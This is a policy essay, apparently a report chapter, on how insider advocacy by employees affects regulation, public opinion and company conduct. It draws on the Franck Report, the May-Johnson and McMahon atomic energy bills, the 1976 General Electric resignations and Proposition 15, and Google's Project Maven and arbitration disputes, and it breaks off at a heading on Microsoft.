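# Insider advocacy on AI risk: its effects on regulation, public opinion and company conduct

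## What insider advocacy is and how its effects can be judged

Insider advocacy is public criticism of an employer or its industry, or a public call for restraint, by people who work there or recently did. Physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb did this in 1945, and technology company staff have since done it over censorship, military contracts and social media. In artificial intelligence (AI), it comes largely from researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies, the companies that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some object to a particular contract or product, while others think the technology itself could cause a catastrophe and that their employers are building it too fast.

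Such acts are easy to find, but their effects are much harder to establish because laws, public attitudes and company policies have many causes. A law passed after a resignation may have been passed for unrelated reasons.

### The forms it takes

The mildest form is an internal complaint to a manager, an ombudsman or a hotline. Strictly speaking, this isn't insider advocacy because the public never hears of it, but public acts often begin as internal complaints. Microsoft tells its staff that they can report concerns about its AI safety framework through existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and that they will be protected from retaliation (punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that promise and gives Microsoft 75% for its speak-up culture. A score of this kind does not show whether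 a company listens to its staff in practice or only promises to.

Insiders who disclose documents give the company's own records to a journalist or a regulator. A collective letter usually contains less detail than such a disclosure but has more names behind it. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed one titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Refusal of work ranges from one engineer declining a project to a strike. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes the Google walkout of November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment and misconduct. Letters, petitions, walkouts and refusals together make up employee activism, which is collective pressure by staff on their employer. In a public resignation, a person leaves and cites the conduct of the employer or the industry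 as the reason. Testimony before a legislature or a court differs from all of these because someone else asks the questions and the answers enter an official record.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* supplied the usual terms for the choice facing unhappy members of an organisation, who can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). Hirschman at first assumed that exit required almost no sacrifice unless loyalty held the person back, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. The American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 reminded him that this is not always true. He also thought that exit tends to weaken voice, because the organisation loses people who would have pressed for change. A quiet departure from an AI company fits this pattern well, since the company loses a critic and the public learns nothing. A public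 resignation fits it less well, because the person leaves in order to speak, though they lose access to new information.

Whistleblowing is narrower than insider advocacy. The best-known definition comes from the management scholars Near and Miceli, whose 1985 paper *Organizational Dissidence* defines it as disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act. On this account, whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a chief executive who calls for slower development is an insider advocate but not a whistleblower. Such cases exist, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) counts four frontier laboratories whose leaders responded to a call for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development across companies rather than halting it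 immediately.

The word "illegitimate" is harder to apply. An engineer who reveals that managers hid a failed safety test is blowing the whistle. But an engineer who argues that the whole industry should slow down is objecting to something lawful that the company regards as its proper business, and Near and Miceli would probably class that as another form of dissent. They also concede that illegitimacy depends on who is judging, so the line is blurry. The distinction still matters in practice because the law tends to protect disclosures of specific wrongs.

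No definition of whistleblowing is universally accepted, as Hersh (2023) notes in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, and scholars disagree about whether a complaint must leave the organisation to count. Near and Miceli include internal complaints. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes their definition alongside a narrower one, which requires the release of non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. The wider definition is better for judging effects, because a complaint that a company quietly acts on is a success that the narrower one would not count.

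Near and Miceli also break whistleblowing into four decisions. An observer decides whether the practice is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to punish the person. If the practice continues, some people start the sequence again by reporting it publicly. The decision to report depends partly on whether people expect it to have an effect. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% named the prospect of achieving something as one of the two things most likely to make them report, and about 40% named protection from retaliation.

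### Why insiders might matter, and why they might not

Insiders know things about AI companies that outsiders don't. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to mounting evidence that frontier AI companies use new systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and warns that they may one day keep their most advanced systems in-house. While a system is used only internally, staff are nearly the only people who can describe how it behaves. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing is especially useful where companies regulate themselves, because no outside inspector is there to find problems. Stoeber (2024) argues in *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* that employee activists can also mobilise colleagues more effectively than outside campaigners can, because they have access to the company's internal politics.

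A researcher who gives up salary or shares to say something unwelcome may be more credible, because they have less obvious reason to exaggerate than a campaigner or a competitor. Experiments can test whether audiences reason this way. Either way, the sacrifice is a sign that the researcher is sincere, but the claim could still be wrong.

Insiders also have influence because their labour is scarce. Belfield's paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that individual AI researchers hold a lot of power because there are not enough of them to go around. The paper attributes the successes of AI activism between 2013 and 2019 to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power, meaning the ability to make the other side worse off if it doesn't agree. Pay at the time reflected the shortage, with specialists who had little or no industry experience able to earn $300,000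 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Scarcity gives insiders leverage over their employers but hardly anyone else, whereas their knowledge and sacrifices can influence anyone who is listening.

All of this assumes that insiders speak, and many do not. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains why staff might censor themselves even when a reviewer invites them to talk. They may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement or be unsure of their legal position. They also all gain from a successful launch or a rising company valuation, so criticism threatens colleagues' money as well as the critic's own. Some employees also sign non-disparagement clauses, which forbid them to criticise the company, often after they have left it.

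Workers can also stop being scarce. Forrest Briscoe, a professor of management, told Edwards in *Better Business Podcast Episode 6* that employees in general seem to have the upper hand for now, but that a recession with a sharp rise in unemployment could quickly change that. Belfield's evidence stops in 2019, so anyone who relies on it today needs to check whether the people who speak out are still hard to replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) reports signs that large AI companies have taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. That evidence is thin, because it comes from outside the academic literature, and it predates the letters and resignations of 2026.

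An insider's view may also be incomplete. Near and Miceli acknowledge that a practice may look wrong to an employee but correct to management because one of them has more information. For example, an engineer may see that her team skipped a test but not know that another team ran a substitute.

The last difficulty is competition. *Who Can Say No?* starts from the observation that frontier AI has no single centre of control. This limits what staff can win by pressing one employer, because rivals need not slow down when that company does. Governments could in principle bind all the companies at once, but Reis doubts that they will want to. Drawing on international political economy, Reis argues that states, above all the United States and China, have reasons to rely on powerful companies for national advantage instead of constraining them. Even a lawmaker who believes an insider's warning may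 therefore vote against regulation.

### What counts as an effect

Insider advocacy may change regulation, public opinion or company conduct. Each of these changes has stages, and claims of success often treat an early stage as a late one. Attention usually comes first, such as headlines, a hearing or a place on an agenda. A voluntary commitment, a company promise that no authority can enforce, goes further. A binding rule is a law, regulation or court order that carries a penalty if broken.

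The gap between the first stage and the last can be very long. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013 to seek an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets autonomously. By the end of that year, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that had dealt with landmines and blinding lasers, had agreed to consider the subject. An open letter followed in 2015, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time Belfield wrote. Belfield credits AI researchers with key roles in getting the issue adopted, but also says they had not secured a ban or stopped military research. Whether the campaign counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on the stage being judged. The parallel with insiders is loose, since Belfield's "AI community" includes professors, students and campaigners as well as company staff.

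Changes in company conduct can be placed in similar stages. Published principles are voluntary, and the company can rewrite them. A change to employment contracts is firmer. Belfield writes that the Google walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration, under which employees had to take legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The change covered only full-time workers, although contractors had walked out too.

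Public opinion does not bind anyone by itself. Some people who hear of an issue change their minds, and a few act on it as voters, customers or job applicants. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* separates the direct effects of activism from the indirect ones. Effects on opinion are mostly indirect, since the insider persuades the public, which then puts pressure on lawmakers or the company. A legislator may also act on an insider's testimony without any change in the polls.

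### How to assign credit

Crediting an insider with a result requires a claim about what would have happened without the insider's act, which nobody can observe. For example, in April 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The order of events doesn't show whether the boycott changed the institute's plans or whether the institute never had such plans and lost nothing by saying so.

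Political scientists study single cases like this with process tracing, which tests a causal claim by following the documented steps between an act and its supposed result. Mahoney says it must establish that the first event happened, that the second came after it, and that the first caused the second. Most popular accounts of insiders who changed the law don't establish the causal link.

In an invented case, an engineer gives a newspaper records in March which show that her company skipped a safety test. In October the legislature passes a law that requires the test and fines companies that skip it, and commentators call it the engineer's law. The committee's files, however, contain a draft from the previous November that already requires the test but has no fines. The fines first appear in an April amendment, whose sponsor attached the engineer's records and gave them as the reason. In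 June an election gives the party that supports the bill a majority. The same party also wins that month in a neighbouring state, where no engineer has disclosed anything, and the legislature there passes the testing requirement in October without fines.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests that sort this evidence by strength:

- The commentators' name for the law is a straw in the wind. It makes the engineer's influence slightly more plausible and settles nothing.
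- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in the running. A cause has to precede its effect, and the duty to test existed four months before the disclosure, so the engineer cannot be its origin.
- The sponsor's note is a smoking gun for the fines. It strongly supports the claim, though its absence would have proved little, since legislators do not write down all their reasons.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this, but several together sometimes can, and here the note and the neighbouring state come close where the fines are concerned.

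So the engineer can be credited with the fines but not with the duty to test. It is doubtful that she helped the bill pass, because the election seems to have been enough to pass it without her.

An admirer of the engineer would never look for the November draft. Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, offer a checklist meant to prevent this kind of oversight. Researchers first name the rival explanations, then build a timeline, mark the points at which events could have gone differently, and search for evidence on the rivals as well as on the favoured explanation. The timeline begins when the proposed cause first appears, which is March in the invented case, so the timeline alone would have missed the draft. Researchers would find it when they searched for evidence on the rival explanations. Ricks and Liu add that counterfactuals show a researcher where to look but are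 not themselves evidence, that comparison with a similar real case can partly serve the same purpose, and that rival explanations may all be partly true.

Real documents are seldom as conclusive as the sponsor's note. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the "Right to Warn" letter in its passage on whistleblowers, so the people who wrote the report knew of the letter, but they might have covered the subject without it. They also drew on a 1989 federal statute, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* had listed a California bill on the same subject in April 2025, two months before the report. Lawmakers and officials also have reason to cite a sympathetic witness for something they already wanted. Collier warns that the same piece of evidence can count as a smoking gun or a straw in the wind, depending on what the researcher assumes about the background, and an official citation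 of an insider is a good example.

The evidence is also uneven across the three kinds of effect. Legislatures leave a record of drafts, amendments and transcripts. Changes in public opinion have to be judged from polls taken before and after the act, preferably with some check on what else was in the news. Company decisions are the hardest to trace, because the deliberations are private and the people who describe them have a stake in the answer. Executives seldom want to admit that staff pressure influenced them, and the staff who applied it would like to think that it did.

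## Nuclear scientists and engineers who warned the public, 1945 to 1976

In the summer of 1945 some of the American scientists who built the atomic bomb privately asked their government not to use it on Japan without warning, but failed to persuade it. That autumn many of the same people campaigned publicly over who should control atomic energy at home, and the bill they opposed never became law. Thirty years later three engineers left General Electric to campaign against nuclear power, and the ballot measure they supported lost by about two to one.

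### Private appeals before Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. As Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out, by 1945 the most urgent work had moved away from the project's Chicago branch, the Metallurgical Laboratory, so staff there had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed them on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the briefing prompted a burst of activity.

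In June 1945, a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, produced a secret report. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it and later credited Franck and the physicist Leo Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any special authority on national policy, but felt obliged to write because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of the world had not heard of.

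The Franck Report argued, mostly on strategic grounds, against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It said secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science and the United States could not hope to control the world's uranium supply. A larger arsenal would not make the country safe either, because an enemy could destroy its crowded cities in one surprise attack. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and other countries would be less willing to trust American promises if the United States had just used the bomb without warning. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

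In the report, Franck and colleagues also argued that if an agreement seemed hopeless, the United States should hide the bomb for as long as possible to extend its lead, because an arms race would begin in earnest once the world knew that the bomb worked. This was a reason to avoid a demonstration as well as an attack. They thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

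The report reached people who could influence the decision. Franck took it to Washington on 12 June, and two days later Compton brought copies to Los Alamos for Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who sat with him on the Interim Committee's scientific panel. The committee re-examined its position on 21 June and again found no alternative to using the bomb.

Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. His first draft, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the laboratory signed it. He also sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded them that the world had condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and said that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for silence. He then softened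 the text to win more support. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which called an atomic attack unjustified unless Japan had first seen the detailed terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them.

Szilard sent the petition up the project's own chain of command, through Compton and Kenneth Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had long disliked Szilard and feared that such meddling would endanger secrecy. He waited until August to send the petition to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. Prompt delivery would probably not have changed the outcome, since the Interim Committee had already confirmed its advice in June. But Szilard had to rely on his opponents to deliver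 his message, and because the bomb was secret, he could not look for allies outside the project.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists could finally argue in public. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced an atomic energy bill that two War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission and allowed military officers to serve as its powerful administrator and deputy. The commission would have had sole custody of the materials, plants and technical information needed to make nuclear fuel and explosives. Security violations would have carried a prison sentence of up to ten years, according to Atomic Archive. May's committee held a single day of hearings, on 9 October, where Groves and other supporters of the bill testified.

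The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, by the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz, describes how Szilard and two other project scientists, Edward Condon and Harold Urey, denounced the short hearings. Szilard and others lobbied members of Congress in Washington, and the scientists set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. They soon had much larger allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

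Other insiders supported the bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer considered it acceptable, and Garisto (2021), in *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, places senior scientists such as Oppenheimer on the administration's side. A legislator who wanted to defer to a famous physicist could have found one on either side, so respect for the men who built the bomb cannot fully explain what happened.

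The campaign's first results are easy to trace. The scientists asked for more hearings, and May added a day on 18 October, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another project physicist, testified. TIME reported that May's committee, flooded with protests from scientists, had begun to overhaul the bill. John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, then gave the president a list of the bill's defects. One was its neglect of research into peaceful uses, which scientists had also criticised. Snyder also advised that a good bill should draw on scientific expertise. Truman then withdrew his support. Snyder could have found the defects without help, so his analysis is not a smoking gun in Collier's sense, but its overlap with the scientists' criticisms makes their influence likely.

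Other factors may also have contributed to the bill's failure. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate with a parliamentary manoeuvre, its backers had sent it to Congress without the approval of the Bureau of the Budget, and many Americans distrusted military power in peacetime. But the bill's sponsors wanted a quick vote on a subject that almost nobody except the scientists understood, and probably nobody else would have explained the objections in time.

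The scientists also influenced the bill that replaced it. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon, with Condon as its adviser, spent most of November and December learning the basics of nuclear physics, and McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, recounts how Rabinowitch asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify the Franck Report as part of the campaign for McMahon's bill. The officer who forwarded the request guessed that the scientists wanted to prove they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. Army censors cut several passages that had no technical content, including one expressing a fear that other nations would see the United States "as a nascent Germany" (Wellerstein is unsure of the word "nascent"). The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had co-founded, printed the censored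 text in May 1946. Publication may have made the scientists more credible in the last weeks of debate over McMahon's bill, but it came too late to help defeat the May-Johnson bill, which Truman had abandoned months earlier.

### What the scientists won in 1946

The May-Johnson bill provided for a civilian commission, at least on paper, so the usual verdict that the scientists won civilian control of atomic energy overstates how much that bill differed from McMahon's. McMahon presented the dispute as a choice between soldiers and civilians, which suited his side. His bill did strengthen civilian control. It replaced the part-time commission with five full-time civilian commissioners, made no exception for serving officers, and gave the commission custody of the weapons, which Groves opposed.

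Congress then gave the military back some of its influence. An amendment created a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission on defence, and the final Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington to lobby for complete civilian control, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

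The scientists did much worse on secrecy, which had been one of their main complaints. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Conservatives in Congress used the scandal to rewrite the bill's section on information. Its title changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and it treated all information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the government chose to release it. The Act allowed the death penalty for disclosure intended to injure the United States, whereas the penalty that had alarmed scientists the previous autumn was ten years in prison. The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission, but its claim that restrictions on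 sharing knowledge were relaxed is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act.

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* more carefully states that McMahon's bill represented the scientists' views in its initial form. On that reading, the scientists had the most influence between October and December 1945, while Congress was choosing which bill to work from. They lost some of that influence when the spy scandal gave lawmakers a reason to distrust physicists. It seems fair to credit them with much of the May-Johnson bill's defeat and part of the Atomic Energy Commission's independence. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

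The Franck Report's main aim, international control, was never achieved. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a scheme in 1946, and American negotiators brought a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and blocked the plan. American scientists could lobby Congress, but they had no comparable influence over Stalin. TIME's *In a Locked Room* reported that many in Congress had doubted that Moscow would ever accept inspectors. Franck and colleagues had warned that mistrust was the only real obstacle to an agreement, and they thought that the manner of the bomb's first use would make it worse. Nobody can test whether demonstrating the bomb on an island would have changed the Soviet answer in 1946.

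### Three engineers leave General Electric

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. Like Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, they made their reasons public. They also told reporters that they would work full time for Proposition 15, a nuclear power measure already on the ballot for California's June primary.

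All three knew the technology well. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had worked on safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation. In TIME's *The San Jose Three*, Minor said he changed his mind after a serious fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate. He also objected to India's test of an atomic bomb and to plans to sell American reactors abroad.

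The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a General Electric spokesman said they had never raised any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power. TIME noted that the men presented no new arguments at their press conference. It also reported that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life, and that some scientists suspected a political motive for the timing. Nobody doubted the sincerity of the three men, who had given up well-paid jobs, but they had brought no secret documents showing that the reactors were unsafe.

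The resignations of the three middle managers quickly gained them real attention from Congress, though only attention. Senator John Pastore, who had promoted nuclear power for two decades, chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the most powerful nuclear committee in Congress. He invited the three to testify on 18 February, within about two weeks of their resignations, alongside an engineer who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader announced the hearing in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*. The published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1976), covers hearings up to 4 March and fills 1,797 pages. The three also prompted the committee to send written safety questions to the government's reactor safety advisers, whose chairman replied in April in *Response to Questions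 Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976).

### Proposition 15 and California's nuclear laws

Federal law capped what nuclear plant owners would have to pay after an accident. The official summary of Proposition 15, *Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that after one year the measure would have stopped new construction and limited existing plants to 60% of their licensed power, unless the cap no longer applied and full compensation was certain. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut their output by a further 10% each year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that safety systems and waste disposal were effective.

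Opponents called it the "Shutdown Initiative". *Special Report*, an election explainer from the time, disputed the label because plants could have kept operating if they met the conditions. But the fear of a shutdown had some basis, because just over a third of either house of the legislature could have blocked the required approval.

The industry responded by funding a campaign against Proposition 15. Nader wrote in *A Down-Home Review of Power* that hundreds of thousands of dollars were coming from companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric itself, on top of huge sums from California's utilities. He was campaigning for the measure, so his account is partisan. The opposing campaign argued that closing plants would raise costs, destroy jobs and force the state to use worse sources of energy, according to *California's Proposition 15*, an analysis by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

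California voted on 8 June. Pacific Gas and Electric reported a record turnout of 70%, and 97% of those voters answered the nuclear question. They rejected the measure by about two to one, and the company concluded that they had found it too drastic. Opposition was weaker in the north of the state. In Sacramento County 40% voted in favour, according to *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, a post-election survey conducted there. The resignations may have won the campaign some votes, but this evidence doesn't isolate their effect.

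The legislature had passed its own nuclear laws, which Governor Jerry Brown signed days before the vote. One barred the state's energy commission from approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing, which separates reusable material from spent fuel, and a third ordered a study of building reactors underground. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the waste disposal condition.

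The engineers resigned in February and the laws followed in June, but the timing alone doesn't show that the resignations led to the laws. The waste law is the hardest to connect with them. Proposition 15, which was on the ballot before they resigned, already included a requirement for proof that waste disposal would work, and a state assembly committee had held hearings on the initiative in late 1975. The engineers' own complaints centred on safety systems and the spread of nuclear technology. The reprocessing law is somewhat closer to their concerns, because reprocessing yields plutonium that can be used in bombs, but its only test was whether the technology was available. The study of underground reactors is closest to Bridenbaugh's work on containment, but a shared subject is weak evidence that the engineers influenced the law.

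The initiative better explains all three laws. It might have closed existing plants, so legislators had good reason to offer something milder that applied only to new ones. The laws may even have helped defeat Proposition 15, because worried voters could reject it knowing that the state had already acted. The engineers' resignations and their testimony in Washington may have made legislators more willing to act, but the pressure for legislation had begun without them.

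*Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) reported that similar measures were on the November ballot in Oregon and Colorado and had been proposed in about 20 other states. California's engineers could help publicise that wider campaign, but they had not started it either.

### Why the results differed

The atomic scientists entered a field with no commercial industry and hardly any policy. In the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), Congress admitted that it could not yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. The political parties had no established positions, and senators had to learn some physics before they could write a bill, so the scientists could teach them and recommend policy at the same time. The War Department was a strong opponent, since it had just won a war and had its own distinguished physicists, but the scientists did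 not face companies that stood to lose customers or towns that stood to lose a power station.

According to *Special Report*, California had three nuclear plants in operation, four under construction and 24 planned by 1976. The industry could pay for advertising and had plenty of experts to answer three former colleagues. It could also tell voters what restrictions would cost them, which nobody could have done in 1945.

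The absence of an industry is only one possible explanation. The scientists were a large, organised group at several laboratories, while the three General Electric engineers joined other people's campaign. The scientists' first task was also easier because they only had to delay a bill to stop it, while supporters of Proposition 15 had to persuade a majority of voters to change the law. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

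The way each decision was made also affected what the insiders could gain. Congress could amend a bill for months, so the scientists could lose on secrecy and still keep a civilian commission. California's voters could only accept or reject Proposition 15 as written, so those who wanted stricter rules but feared a shutdown had no way to say so on the ballot. The legislature could offer them a compromise, which is one reason it was the legislature that passed California's lasting restrictions on nuclear power.

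## Staff protests against military AI, from Project Maven to 2026

The Google employees who objected to military AI in 2018 wanted to change their employer's policy, whereas the nuclear scientists and engineers had wanted to change government policy. Within about three months, Google agreed to let a Pentagon contract lapse and promised not to build weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. In April 2026, it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon on the same day that more than 600 employees asked it not to.

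### Project Maven and the AI principles

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects, so that analysts could focus on the footage that mattered. Google joined that September as a subcontractor without announcing it.

Most Google staff found out about the company's work on Project Maven in late February 2018, when details spread on an internal mailing list. The technology site Gizmodo published the story on 6 March. Google responded that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees were not reassured, because the Pentagon, once it had the software, could easily use it to help launch weapons.

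They made this argument in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, opening with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when the New York Times published it on 4 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that roughly 4,000 people eventually signed, nearly one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees had resigned in protest by mid-May.

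On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Six days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google gave up less than the letter had asked for. It finished the contract, which still had nine months to run, and kept the right to work with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The ban on weapons covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people, so software that helps an analyst find a truck might still have been allowed. The principles were a voluntary commitment, and Google alone decided what they permitted. They had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth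 up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

The evidence that staff caused the Maven decision is unusually good. Greene reportedly told them that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that remark is close to conclusive. Google also had no obvious commercial reason to leave, since internal emails had forecast that the work could grow to $250 million a year. But Maven was worth only about $9 million to Google at the start, so giving up the contract cost it little.

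The protest changed Google's conduct but did much less to change what the Pentagon could do, because the military bought similar technology from Google's competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone footage work. The data analysis company Palantir also became a leading Maven contractor, and in 2024 it won a further contract worth up to $480 million.

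### How Google returned to military work

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees feared that the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians. Google said the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week, about 50 in total by the campaigners' count. Google said that the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work, while the campaigners said that some of those dismissed had not taken part. Google kept the contract. An employer can more easily justify dismissing staff for a sit-in than for a letter, so the contrast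 with 2018 doesn't prove that Google had become less tolerant. But a letter also failed in 2024, when about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, asked Google to end its military contracts and got no such promise.

Google deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. In a co-written blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason, according to IBTimes UK. He also argued in the post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. By December the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that ran on Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

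Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism up to 2019 partly to staff bargaining power, which later declined. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, about 6% of its workforce. Google had parted with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent internal critic, in 2020, and after the Nimbus dismissals employees knew they could lose their jobs for protesting.

The job cuts can't explain why Google went back to military work, though, because it won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, a month before it announced them. The best AI researchers also stayed hard to replace, since companies were offering a few of them enormous pay packages in 2025. Layoffs probably reduced the leverage of ordinary engineers far more than that of the DeepMind scientists who signed many of the later letters.

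The market for defence work probably matters more. In 2018 Google gave up a contract worth about $9 million. By 2026, according to IBTimes UK, the Pentagon's annual AI budget had reached $13.4 billion, and its agreements with leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. Google's rivals had also shown after Maven that they would take the work it turned down. This fits Google's own explanation about competition fairly well, although Hassabis was referring to competition between countries, and Google also faced competition from other American companies.

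### The walkout and the arbitration law

Google staff won a more lasting change in November 2018. The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, $90 million when he left, despite finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the accusation. Staff walked out after the report, and the organisers demanded an end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination, along with equal pay and an employee representative on the board.

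A week after the walkout, Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. Facebook made a similar change the next day. In February 2019 Google extended the change to all employment disputes involving its own staff, but it never gave employees the board seat they had asked for. Microsoft and Uber had dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims before Google did, so Google might have followed them eventually, but the timing suggests that the walkout at least hastened its decision.

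In March 2022 President Biden signed a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they had agreed to arbitration beforehand. Members of Congress had introduced the first version in December 2017, eleven months before the Google walkout, with the support of the former Fox News presenter Gretchen Carlson. Some accounts link the law to the walkout, which can't have been its origin but may have helped it pass by persuading large employers to stop requiring arbitration in such cases, leaving fewer of them to oppose the bill. The House approved it by 335 votes to 97. Google employees had also lobbied in Washington in 2019 for a broader bill covering all employment disputes, which never passed the Senate.

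The difference in cost may explain why Google kept its change to arbitration but dropped its weapons pledge. Ending forced arbitration cost Google little, and no rival could win business by keeping it. A company that refuses a military contract, however, loses the revenue to a competitor.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

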